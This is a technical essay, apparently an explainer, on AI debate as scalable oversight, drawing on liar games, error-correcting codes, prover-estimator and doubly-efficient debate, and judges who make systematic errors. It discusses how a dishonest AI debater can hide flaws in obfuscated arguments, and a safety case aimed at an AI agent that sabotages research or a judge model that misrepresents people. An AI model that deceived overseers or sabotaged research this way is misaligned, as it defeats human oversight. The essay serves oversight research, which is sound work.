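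Different questions can sometimes take the place of repeated ones. The survey *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) models permanent hardware faults as a search in which the checker may never ask the same question twice. If at most one answer is false and there are more than three possibilities, the checker needs no more questions than if repetition were allowed, because other questions can test the doubtful answer. This assumes that a fault affects only one question. If a judge misunderstands a term, asking about a step in different words helps only if the new wording avoids the term.

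### One number in a million

In 1961 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi described a guessing game in which some answers are wrong because the person answering "misunderstands the question or does not know certain facts". Stanislaw Ulam later proposed a similar game, apparently independently. One player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions, knowing that the first player may lie once or twice. The liar chooses when to lie, so the questioner needs a strategy that always works. Pelc notes that researchers use "errors" and "lies" as synonyms. AI debate is a practical case in which the lies are deliberate, though Pelc notes that such cases are hard to find apart from wartime interference.

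Without lies, the questioner needs 20 questions. If at most one answer can be a lie, the questioner needs 25. Asking each question twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree, could take 41.

Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, explain the figure by counting. In a game of q questions, each number is compatible with q + 1 sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. No sequence may be compatible with two numbers, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. There are 2^q sequences in all, so a million numbers require

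1,000,000 × (q + 1) ≤ 2^q

With 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and the right side about 16.8 million, so 24 are too few. With 25, the figures are 26 million and 33.6 million.

To succeed in 25 questions, the questioner first asks for each of the number's 20 binary digits. One number fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. The questioner then asks whether the target is in a set that contains the first number and about half of the others. A "no" leaves at most 16 possibilities and means that the liar has used the lie, so four ordinary halving questions finish the search. After a "yes", the questioner divides the remaining numbers in the same way. Asking only whether the first number is correct could fail, because a "no" would leave 21 possibilities, too many for the four remaining questions.

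Two lies raise the number of questions to 29, and three raise it to 33. For nine or more lies, Pelc gives the formula 3e + 26, where e is the number of lies, so each further lie adds three questions.

### Three thresholds

Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, let the liar lie in up to a fixed fraction r of the answers, so the number of lies can grow with the length of the game. If r is below a threshold, which depends on how much freedom the liar has, the questioner can always win with a number of questions proportional to log n, where n is the number of possibilities. Above the threshold, the questioner can't be sure of winning however many questions are allowed, unless n is small.

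| What the liar may do | Threshold for r |
|---|---|
| Lie in at most a fraction r of the answers given so far, at every point in the game | 1/2 |
| Lie in at most a fraction r of all answers, at any time | 1/3 |
| See every question before answering any, then lie in at most a fraction r | 1/4 |

When the liar sees all the questions first, the questioner has to fix them without knowing any answers. Each question splits the candidates into a "yes" group and a "no" group, which separates at most about half of all pairs. So some pair has the same true answers to at least about half the questions. The liar picks such a pair and, where their true answers differ, gives the first candidate's answer half the time and the second's the other half. At most about a quarter of the answers are then lies, whichever candidate is the real target, and the questioner can't tell the two candidates apart.

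A questioner who hears each answer before asking the next question can concentrate on the candidates that still fit. Gupta and Zhang (2025), in *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback*, give a strategy that nevertheless lets the liar win when a third of the answers may be lies. With three candidates and 300 questions, the liar tracks, for each candidate, how many of the answers so far would be lies if it were the target. A question can separate at most one candidate from the other two, and the liar gives the answer that raises only that candidate's count. Once the middle count reaches 100, the liar always gives the answer that would be true if the candidate with that count were the target.

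Suppose this happens after 240 questions. The three counts add up to at most 240, and the higher two are at least 100 each, so the lowest is at most 40. The remaining 60 questions can't raise it above 100. Two candidates therefore finish with at most 100 lies each, a third of the 300 questions. The result is the same whenever the switch occurs.

This strategy may require many lies early in the game. In the extreme case, two candidates' counts both reach 100 after only 200 questions, so if either were the target, half of the answers so far would be lies. A limit that applies at every point rules this out, which is why the threshold rises to 1/2. At 1/2, the liar can keep two candidates possible indefinitely.

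### Which questions the checker can ask

Spencer and Winkler's questioner may ask whether the target belongs to any set they choose. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (2004), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, restricted the questions and found that under some restrictions the questioner cannot be sure of finding the target.

One type of question that still works asks whether the target is in a particular branch of a tree. The questioner asks about the left half of the current branch and, after a "no", about the right half. If both answers are "no", at least one of them is false, or the earlier answer that led to this branch was. The questioner discards all three answers and goes back up a level. Every three answers discarded this way include at least one lie, so a liar limited to less than a third of the answers eventually runs out of lies. For a million possibilities, 59 questions are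 always enough if up to 10% of the answers may be lies, and 410 are enough at 30%.

If the questioner may ask only for single binary digits of a number, the liar can put all the lies on one digit. When the liar may lie in a fraction r of the answers, the questioner can recover at most 1/r − 1 digits, however many questions there are. If r is 5%, that limit is 19 digits, so the liar can hide a number between one and a million, which takes 20 digits to identify.

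Asking about the individual steps of an argument is like asking for single digits. With 1,000 steps, a liar who sees all the questions in advance needs to falsify only about 1/2,000 of the answers, or 0.05%, in a long game. This is nearly the same share that an adversary needed to overturn nine votes per step. If the questioner chooses the questions one at a time, the liar still needs only 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In both cases, the liar's answers are consistent both with all the steps being true and with one particular step being false.

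Checking a branch tolerates over 300 times as many lies as checking single steps, so a judge would benefit greatly from ruling on large subclaims. But debate breaks up large subclaims because the judge can't rule on them. Dhagat and colleagues point out that questions that combine digits work even better. A questioner who may ask whether an odd number of chosen digits are 1 can use an error-correcting code and win even with questions fixed in advance. For an argument, the equivalent question would be whether an odd number of steps in some set are true, which nobody can judge without checking every step.

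### Random and adversarial channels

Sending a message over an unreliable line is essentially the same problem. The sender knows the message, as the player being questioned knows the number, and the line may change some bits, as that player may lie. If the receiver reports each bit as it arrives, the sender can choose the next one accordingly, as a questioner adapts to earlier answers. Pelc shows that a search strategy converts directly into a code with such feedback, and vice versa. An ordinary code, without feedback, corresponds to questions fixed in advance.

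When the line flips bits randomly and independently, communication is possible at any flip rate below 1/2. At 30%, each transmitted bit carries 0.12 bits of information, so a good code for long messages must send about eight and a half bits for each bit of message. If an adversary chooses which 30% to flip, no ordinary code with more than a few possible messages can guarantee that the receiver recovers the right one. Gupta and Zhang put the limit on adversarial flips at 1/4 without feedback and 1/3 with it, the same as the thresholds for a liar.

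Above these limits, the receiver can still narrow the message down to a short list. With feedback, a list of two candidates is enough for any adversarial flip rate below 3/7, or about 43%. Without feedback, longer lists raise the limit as close to 1/2 as desired. The adversary's extra power is therefore mostly the ability to keep a few false candidates on the list with the true one. A receiver with some independent way to recognise the true candidate can tolerate much higher flip rates.

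A conversation is harder to protect than a single message, because each reply depends on the one before. If two people encode each of 1,000 messages separately, an adversary can concentrate its errors on one of them. Corrupting just over a quarter of that message, or about 0.025% of the whole conversation, can make everything after it useless.

In the 1990s Leonard Schulman proved that two parties can complete any two-way conversation even if an adversary corrupts a fixed fraction of the symbols, 1/240 in his construction, while making the conversation longer by only a constant factor. He used a tree code, in which each symbol depends on everything the sender has said so far. The parties can therefore detect an earlier misunderstanding from later symbols and go back to it. The method also handles random errors at any rate below 1/2, because repeating each symbol a fixed number of times brings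 the error rate below 1/240.

Mark Braverman and Anup Rao raised the share of adversarial errors that a protocol can tolerate to just under 1/4, and to just under 1/8 when every symbol is a single bit. No conversation with a fixed speaking order can do better than 1/4 in general. One of the two parties sends at most half of the symbols, and an adversary who corrupts half of those can make two different inputs look equally likely to the other party. *Strategy in Ulam's Game and Tree Code Give Error-Resistant Protocols* connects this work to guessing games. When several parties each hold part of an input, they can compute a function of it despite a limited number of errors if and only if a questioner can determine the function's value despite the same number of lies.

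### Limits on the adversary's computation

The adversary in these theorems can do unlimited computation. Richard Lipton proposed in 1994 that a real channel can't, and that this makes its errors much easier to correct. In his scheme, the sender and receiver share a secret random string, which the sender uses to shuffle the encoded bits and disguise their values. The adversary can still flip 30% of the bits but can't tell which ones matter, so after the receiver undoes the shuffle, the errors fall in random places. With a long enough secret, this works against any adversary. Against one with limited computation, a short secret is enough, because both sides can expand it into a long string that the adversary can't distinguish from a random one.

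Silvio Micali, Chris Peikert, Madhu Sudan and David Wilson showed in 2005 that the sender and receiver needn't share a secret. The sender has a private key for signing messages, and everyone, including the adversary, knows the matching public key. The sender signs the message and then encodes it. The receiver decodes to a short list of candidates and keeps the one with a valid signature. An adversary who can't forge signatures can't add a false candidate with a valid signature, so the receiver can recover the message even if the adversary flips nearly half the bits.

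Venkatesan Guruswami and Adam Smith studied what codes can achieve without keys or shared secrets. If the adversary has to choose which positions to flip without seeing the transmitted bits, efficient codes can carry as much information as is possible against random errors. Codes can also reach this rate if the adversary sees the bits but has limited computing power, but the receiver may get a short list of messages instead of a single one. If the adversary can flip more than 1/4 of the bits, even a very simple adversary can prevent the receiver from identifying the message uniquely. Limiting the adversary's computation is therefore not enough for unique decoding at those rates, and the honest side also needs something the adversary lacks, such as a key or a shared secret.

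### What a debate can supply

Every positive result here depends on a limit on the share of false answers, and the rules of a debate don't obviously set one. A dishonest debater can lie on every question. If the two debaters contradict each other throughout, exactly half of the answers are lies, which is too many for all three games. The judge can then decide between them only by checking something directly. A judge's low error rate on a test set doesn't provide a limit either, because a debater helps choose the questions.

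The liar also sees the questions. A judge can avoid the worst of the three games by revealing the questions one at a time, use cross-examination to stop a debater from adjusting earlier answers, and choose at random which steps to check. But debate has no close equivalent to Lipton's shuffle, which makes an encoded message meaningless to the adversary until the receiver unscrambles it. Debaters and human judges have to be able to understand the questions put to them, and a debater who understands a question can usually tell which step it concerns.

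A debate does meet the assumption of limited computation, since no AI system can search every possible argument. In coding theory, this limit helps by stopping the adversary from doing something the honest parties can do, such as producing a valid signature. In an obfuscated argument, it hinders the honest debater instead. Prover-estimator debate tries to make the limit hinder the dishonest debater. An honest opponent assigns probabilities to the subclaims, and the dishonest debater can't distinguish those probabilities from the truth.

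## Debate protocols built to withstand obfuscated arguments

The simplest way to stop a debater from hiding a flaw is to make her write out the whole argument. An honest opponent can then check every line and never has to choose a branch without knowing what is below it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this idea in doubly-efficient debate, so named because the honest debater and the judge both need only limited time. Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, returns to the argument tree and lets the honest opponent state how unsure he is instead of having to find the flaw.

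### Writing everything out

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice works through a set of instructions, some of which call for human judgement. For example, she might review studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, with an instruction to leave out studies that have clear methodological flaws. Alice records every step, including her prediction of what a human would say about each study. Bob then names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

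If the work takes T steps, each honest debater needs time on the order of T log T, and the number of questions the judge answers doesn't grow with T. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because a false record contains a false step, which Bob can find by redoing the work.

The drawback is that a human must be able to judge every step. A model may reach its answer through shortcuts it learned in training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the case where spelling out such a shortcut takes as many steps as there are words in the training data. For a piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

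Recursion lets the debaters write out far fewer steps, but only if Bob can tell which one to challenge. Suppose Alice's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to spell out for a human, so the full record has a million steps. If Alice writes down her own 1,000 steps and spells out only the one Bob picks, the total is 2,000. But some of her steps may be claims that neither debater can evaluate, and she can hide a false one among them. Bob then needs all of those claims spelled out, which can take up to a million steps.

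The post suggests letting Bob challenge Alice to solve related problems whose answers he has planted. For instance, if Alice's argument depends on knowing where a large number has factors, Bob could multiply two primes and ask her to factor the product. If she can't, she probably couldn't have known that her own claims were true. This approach works only in some cases.

### A judge whose answers vary

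People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for a judge whose answers are independent random draws. Alice states a probability for each answer, such as a 75% chance that the judge would call a study flawed. If Bob disputes that probability, the protocol checks it by averaging repeated answers from the judge.

Small errors in many probabilities can add up to a large error in the conclusion. The protocol therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. The number of judgements needed grows with K².

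If a conclusion needs 1,000 steps, all of which the judge is certain to accept, lowering each probability by 0.001 cuts the chance of the conclusion from 100% to 37%, and K is about 1,000. K² is then a million, so the protocol saves nothing. For a majority vote over 1,000 answers that are each right 90% of the time, K is at most 2.5, because the probabilities have to fall to about one half before the majority changes. Even with K = 1, the judge would have to answer the disputed question about 20 million times, using the constants in the published proof.

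### Betting on the estimator's mistakes

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. Bob may be like a programmer who is sure that an enormous function contains bugs but can't say where.

Alice begins by answering the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small payment if it matches her answer. Each round then has four steps:

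1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers drawn for earlier ones. Random draws from his probabilities show whether the current claim would come out true.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the one in dispute in the next round.

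Suppose Bob gave the current claim a probability of 40% and Alice said this was too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims make the claim true 90% of the time, Alice gains half of the round's stake on average. She would have lost half on average by saying "too high", and neither gained nor lost anything by saying "about right". Bob's score is the negative of Alice's. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random draws.

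The stakes grow towards the leaves. In the version with the main guarantees, they rise by a factor of 8/ε each round, where ε is the size of error that the protocol tolerates. If ε is 0.1, the factor is 80, so in a tree with two rounds of splitting, the opening payment is at most 1/512,000 and the later stakes are 1/6,400, 1/80 and 1. An honest Alice can lose early bets against a lying Bob and still finish ahead, because he must eventually contradict himself or face the judge, and that bet is worth more than everything she has lost.

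### One false subclaim in a hundred

Suppose the main claim is false, and Alice splits it into 100 subclaims that must all be true for it to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which.

Instead of guessing where the flaw is, Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Alice now has to pick one and say in which direction he is wrong. If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 of the stake when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Her average gain is

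0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The opposite bet also averages zero. If she hides a flaw the same way at the next level, each new subclaim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, and Bob's estimate for the one she picks is probably off by only 0.0001.

Bob's estimates must also be consistent with his view that the main claim is false. If he treated the 100 subclaims as independent, his estimates would imply a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that all of them were true. Alice could then gain by saying that his estimate for the main claim was too low. He avoids this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier draws, so every set of draws contains exactly one false subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the simple figure of 1/q in their example and don't work through the conditional estimates, which can be far from 99% for the last few subclaims.

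### The two guarantees

The soundness theorem limits what a prover can earn by giving wrong answers. Let n be the length of the question in bits. For every strategy of Alice's, in whatever class of strategies she is able to use, some strategy for Bob ensures that

E[Alice's payoff] ≤ P[Alice's answer is right] / n + η

Both the average and the probability are over a distribution of questions, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. The theorem doesn't require Alice's arguments to be stable, or anyone to be able to settle her subclaims. It doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on each question.

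The completeness theorem says that an honest prover can earn almost the maximum. It requires her to be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, and the argument to be stable. If each condition holds for at least a share 1 − γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them, whatever Bob does,

E[Alice's payoff] ≥ (1 − ε) / n

Together, the theorems imply that honesty is Alice's best strategy if she commits to a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it. When both conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions in every such equilibrium. This guarantees only that she is right on more than 60% of questions for ε = 0.1. Raising the guarantee to 96% requires ε = 0.01, which makes the stakes grow 800-fold each round. If honest arguments aren't stable, Bob can beat a truthful Alice. Her average payoff may then fall below a known threshold,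 in which case the developers can tell that training has failed.

To construct Bob's strategy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments, Alice cannot distinguish his probabilities from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the truth. The construction proves that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

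The size of that Bob is on the order of

q × 2²�q × n × d² / η²

where d is the depth of the tree and each unit of work may include running Alice once.

The second factor is 2 to the power 2q, because Bob has to represent a probability for every combination of answers to the q subclaims. For fixed q, his work grows only polynomially with the length of the question, and in that sense he doesn't need much more computation than Alice. But with 100 subclaims the factor is about 10⁶⁰. In the hidden-flaw example Bob has a shortcut, since a simple pattern describes all his probabilities, but the theorem doesn't guarantee such a shortcut in general.

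The two debaters, Alice and Bob, must also have similar knowledge. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory treats them as the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against.

### What stability requires

An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. In symbols, if |pᵢ − qᵢ| < ε for every subclaim i, then

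|P_p[conclusion] − P_q[conclusion]| < ρε

where pᵢ and qᵢ are two sets of probabilities for the subclaims, each conditional on the earlier ones, and ρ is less than 1. The theorems above use ρ = 1/2. With ε = 0.1, errors of up to ten percentage points in the subclaims may then move the conclusion by at most five.

A majority vote over three true subclaims passes this test. If each subclaim has at least a 90% chance of coming out true, regardless of how the others come out, the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If only two of the three subclaims are true, the argument fails the test, because lowering each true subclaim's chance of coming out true to 90% cuts the chance of a majority to 81%. A conclusion that needs all of its subclaims also fails. So does a conclusion that rests on a single subclaim, because any error in that subclaim becomes an error in the conclusion.

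Without stability, a lying Bob could spread a large error across many subclaims. Suppose all 100 subclaims of a conjunctive argument are true, and he gives each a probability of 99%. His estimates then support a probability of 37% for a conclusion that is certainly true, but Alice can't point to any subclaim on which he is wrong by more than one percentage point.

### Stability from independent evidence

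Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an unstable argument stable by adding votes. They replace each question to the judge with s others that bear on the same point, and require that

P[a given answer is right | the other answers] ≥ 1 − ε/(4n)

A problem that meets this condition is called s-supported. Like the condition for random faults with hostile values, it allows some dependence as long as the chance of error stays low whatever else has gone wrong. A weaker version requires each answer to be right only two-thirds of the time and compensates with more votes.

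The construction follows von Neumann's method of copies and majority votes, with separate evidence for each copy. The result is stable with ρ = 1/2, but each layer multiplies the evidence needed. If each vote uses 51 copies, two layers require 2,601 independent pieces of evidence for every original question, and three layers require 132,651.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that querying the judge cannot verify this independence, which requires other knowledge of where the evidence comes from. An unstable argument on its own only makes the protocol less useful, because an honest prover may lose. Adding votes, however, makes safety depend on independence, because it replaces the original question with one about what most of the evidence supports. If the evidence shares a mistake, the two questions can have different answers, and the protocol rewards Alice for the wrong answer.

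In the discussion of the post, Irving also stressed that Alice must be able to answer every subclaim. Without this condition, one could encode any problem as a polynomial and treat its values at many points as separate pieces of evidence. This would provide plenty of redundancy, but Alice might not be able to compute the values.

### How many votes correlated evidence is worth

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* (2026), a forum note, analyzes what happens when the evidence is not independent. Its author doesn't work on debate protocols and posted the note because nobody had checked it. In its main example, every piece of evidence shares a single blind spot, so a majority vote is no more reliable than one vote, as with the nine judges.

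For weaker correlations, the note compares the votes with a smaller number of independent ones. Let k votes each have error rate p, and let every pair have correlation r. Each vote has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r × p(1 − p). There are k variances and k(k − 1) covariances in the sum, so the share of wrong votes has variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For m independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

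m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, m approaches 1/r, the rule of thumb mentioned at the start for large sets of votes. With a correlation of 0.01, 100 votes are worth about 50 independent ones, 1,000 are worth about 91, and no number of votes is worth more than 100.

This calculation compares variances, and it can greatly understate how often the majority is wrong. Suppose each vote is wrong a third of the time. With 101 independent votes, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of questions. Now suppose there are a very large number of votes with a correlation of 0.01, caused by a blind spot that makes all of them wrong on 0.5% of questions. The effective number of votes is still 100, but the majority is wrong about 18 times as often.

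The note also gives an upper bound on the majority's error rate, from a standard result called Cantelli's inequality. For a large number of votes and p below 1/2, it is

r p(1 − p) / (r p(1 − p) + (1/2 − p)²)

For p = 1/3 and r = 0.01, this is 7.4%. The votes can come arbitrarily close to this figure if slightly more than half of them are wrong on 7.4% of questions and about 32% are wrong on the rest. Here, a blind spot that makes every vote wrong does much less harm than one that makes a bare majority wrong, although the note describes the first kind as the worst case.

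The bound is also not always tight, as the note claims. To reach it, the share of wrong votes on the good questions has to be p − r p(1 − p)/(1/2 − p), which can't be negative. This requires

r ≤ (1/2 − p) / (1 − p)

For p = 1/3, the limit is a correlation of 1/4, where the bound is 2p, the most that Markov's inequality allows. At higher correlations the true maximum falls, reaching p when all the votes are identical (r = 1), while the note's formula keeps rising. At r = 1 and p = 1/3, the formula gives 89%, although the majority is wrong only 33% of the time.

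The formula can underestimate the majority's error rate when there are few votes. Suppose each of nine votes is wrong on 10% of questions. Exactly five votes are wrong on 3.6% of questions, exactly one is wrong on 72%, and none are wrong on the rest, with the wrong votes chosen at random each time. Any two votes are both wrong on 1% of questions, so their correlation is zero and the formula gives a majority error rate of zero. The majority is actually wrong on 3.6% of questions, 40 times as often as it would be if the votes were independent.

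### When a shared blind spot matters

Whether a shared blind spot ruins an argument depends on the error rate and on how many questions the argument contains. For questions of length n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the rate in the definition of s-supported problems, ε/(4n), is one error in 40,000. The theorem covers arguments with up to nᶜ questions for a fixed c, which is 1,000 questions if c is 1 and a million if c is 2. The table gives the chance that at least one majority is wrong when all the votes on a question fail together.

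| Error rate of each piece of evidence | 1,000 questions, each with its own blind spot | 1,000,000 questions, each with its own blind spot | One blind spot behind every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 33% |
| 1 in 40,000 | 2.5% | almost 100% | 0.0025% |

At the lower rate, an argument with 1,000 questions survives even if the votes add no protection. The expected number of wrong majorities is at most nᶜ × ε/(4n), which is ε/4 when c is 1. With a million questions it is 25, and a conjunctive argument, which needs every answer to be right, will almost certainly fail. A blind spot shared by several parts of the tree makes failure more likely, as the note suggests, if the parts are meant to back each other up. But a conjunctive argument fails less often when its errors occur together.

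These figures assume that blind spots turn up by chance and that no debater has built the argument around one.

The note proposes estimating the correlation from past debates and distrusting any majority whose bound is too high. At an error rate of one in three, a few dozen questions with known answers would show that the votes fail together. At one in 40,000, a tester would need tens of thousands of questions to see a single failure. The note concedes that a patient adversary could also build up a clean record first. It doesn't dispute the theorem, which is correct under its assumptions.

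### Barnes's objection

In her comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

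Jacob Pfau, another commenter, asked whether the result should at least be news to people who had thought obfuscation could make false claims win. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem for true claims. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but must then also ignore honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original report, such as the proof that a primality test is reliable, which is a chain of steps that all have to be right.

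She saw two grounds for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. The honest side in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The second was that a protocol might be able to tell whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one, which would let a judge trust some long, unstable arguments.

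Irving agreed with her. He and Brown-Cohen had written that their paper offers one route to stability and doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving also thought most later experiments on supervising AI had been too small to detect obfuscation. Pfau proposed a test in which debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and the judge can't see the proof. Debaters would have to argue from a sense of which proof is natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence there.

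### Sampling in place of betting

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, replaced the bets with random sampling in October 2026. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This sum, the fractional block sensitivity, measures how easily a few errors could change the conclusion. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

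In the 99-paper example, at least 17 of the 66 papers that Alice counts must be wrong if her answer is false, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the weights sum to about 3.9. If the claim needs all 99 papers, each has a weight of 1 and the sum is 99. If the weights sum to at most S and Alice's answer is false, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/S. Over d levels, he exposes her with probability at least 1/Sᵈ. With S = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so Bob needs about 4,700 debates to have a 99% chance of catching her at least once. A full five-level tree with 99 branches at each split would have about 9.5 billion leaves.

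This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate is sound only on average. Bob also uses the same method whatever Alice does. He needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims but not which of them are true, and he never needs the enormous table of probabilities. The protocol handles the same class of stable problems, so Barnes's objection still applies.

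The limit that Li and colleagues proved on checking obfuscated arguments also shows that the number of questions sampling requires can't be reduced much. On a five-level tree in which every split has a sensitivity of at least 4, a checker needs at least 820 questions to be right 90% of the time.

### Proofs without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi replace the two debaters with a single prover. The prover carries out the computation and lists every question it would ask the judge, with the answers. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that no entry can be changed later, and proves that the computation gives the claimed result with those answers. The verifier then picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them and asks the judge the same questions.

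The method requires the computation to be ε-robust, so a prover with a false result must falsify more than a fraction ε of the judge's answers. If ε is 1%, 459 random checks catch such a prover at least 99% of the time. The most efficient version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Another is secure against any prover but needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers.

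Robustness covers errors in any position, so the proof doesn't need them to be independent. But an ordinary argument isn't robust. As a remedy, Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority. In the thousand-step argument with nine votes per step, five false votes are enough to flip a step. Catching the prover 99% of the time then takes about 8,300 random checks, nearly as many as the 9,000 votes.

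Some such limit is unavoidable. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover proof works for every computation that consults a black box, such as human judgement. If the result depends on every answer the black box gives, the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi reduce the checks to a single question if the judge's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. A database can be put into that form, but there is no obvious way to put human judgement into it.

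*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses the verifier's control over the model it is checking. The verifier can return the model to an earlier point in the conversation and ask it something else, much as Barnes and her colleagues questioned saved copies of a debater.

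## A judge who errs on a small share of unknown questions

All of these methods end by putting questions to a judge, usually a person, and repeating a question doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### What the safety case sketch needs from judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They focused on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. In their sketch, the company trains the agent by debate and keeps training it while it works.

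A developer who relies on this plan has to defend four claims. Training must have brought the agent close to optimal play in the debate game. Optimal play must make it answer correctly nearly all the time. Its error rate must stay low while it works, and the remaining errors must not be able to cause serious harm. For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and about 0.1% of them are bad, the developer has to show that sabotage would take many more than ten bad actions.

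The judge matters most for the claim that optimal play leads to correct answers. Buhl and colleagues treat debate as a shortcut to the answer that would result if the judge ruled on every leaf of the argument tree. If the judge is wrong about enough leaves, that answer is wrong, and a debate that works perfectly will reproduce it.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, at random. An honest debater then wins 90% of debates against a liar, so training still rewards honesty. But if the judge is always wrong about the same tenth of questions, a liar wins every debate about them, and more training makes the debaters better at lying about those questions.

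In a comment, Irving gives an example of an error that might be systematic. People love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work, and many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise automated safety research.

In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges does the judging. Systematic errors could arise because people are wrong or because the model misrepresents them, perhaps deliberately. Developers could test people on mathematics, where the answers can be checked, but the results may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, developers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. It is also unclear what error rate would be low enough. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. One remedy they suggest is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

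### Letting the opponent rewrite answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, developed this idea into a protocol. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Designers can deal separately with any errors they already know about.

Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a set of questions to reject, with total probability at most ε under μ. Whenever the judge answers one of these questions, Bob may replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every allowed set of rewrites.

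This protects against the judge's errors because the questions that the judge gets wrong form one of the sets that Bob can choose. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can reject exactly those questions and put in the right answers. Alice then loses, as she would in front of a perfect judge.

Bob can also use the rule dishonestly, replacing right answers with wrong ones when Alice's claim is true. An honest Alice therefore has to overcome both the judge's errors and Bob's changes, which together can affect up to a 2ε fraction of the questions. Her argument needs redundancy, like a circuit that withstands an adversary who corrupts a fraction of its gates.

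### An argument with nine leaves

Suppose μ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions and ε is 0.3%, so Bob can rewrite three answers. Alice's argument has nine leaves, each a different question, and the judge would answer "true" to all of them. Whether Alice or Bob wins depends on how the leaves support the claim.

| What the claim requires | Rewrites needed to defeat it | Winner if Bob has three |
|---|---|---|
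| All nine leaves are true | 1 | Bob |
| Three groups of three leaves, with a majority true in every group | 2 | Bob |
| Three separate arguments of three steps, at least one of them fully true | 3 | Bob |
| Three groups of three leaves, with a majority true in at least two groups | 4 | Alice |
| A majority of all nine leaves is true | 5 | Alice |

In the third row, Bob breaks one step in each of the three arguments. In the fourth row, he would have to change two leaves in each of two groups.

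The table takes the judge's answers as they are. Suppose all nine leaves are true, but the judge is already wrong about three of them. Six then appear true, and Bob can defeat the majority with only two rewrites. To be sure of winning, Alice needs an argument that survives six wrong answers, such as a majority vote over 13 leaves.

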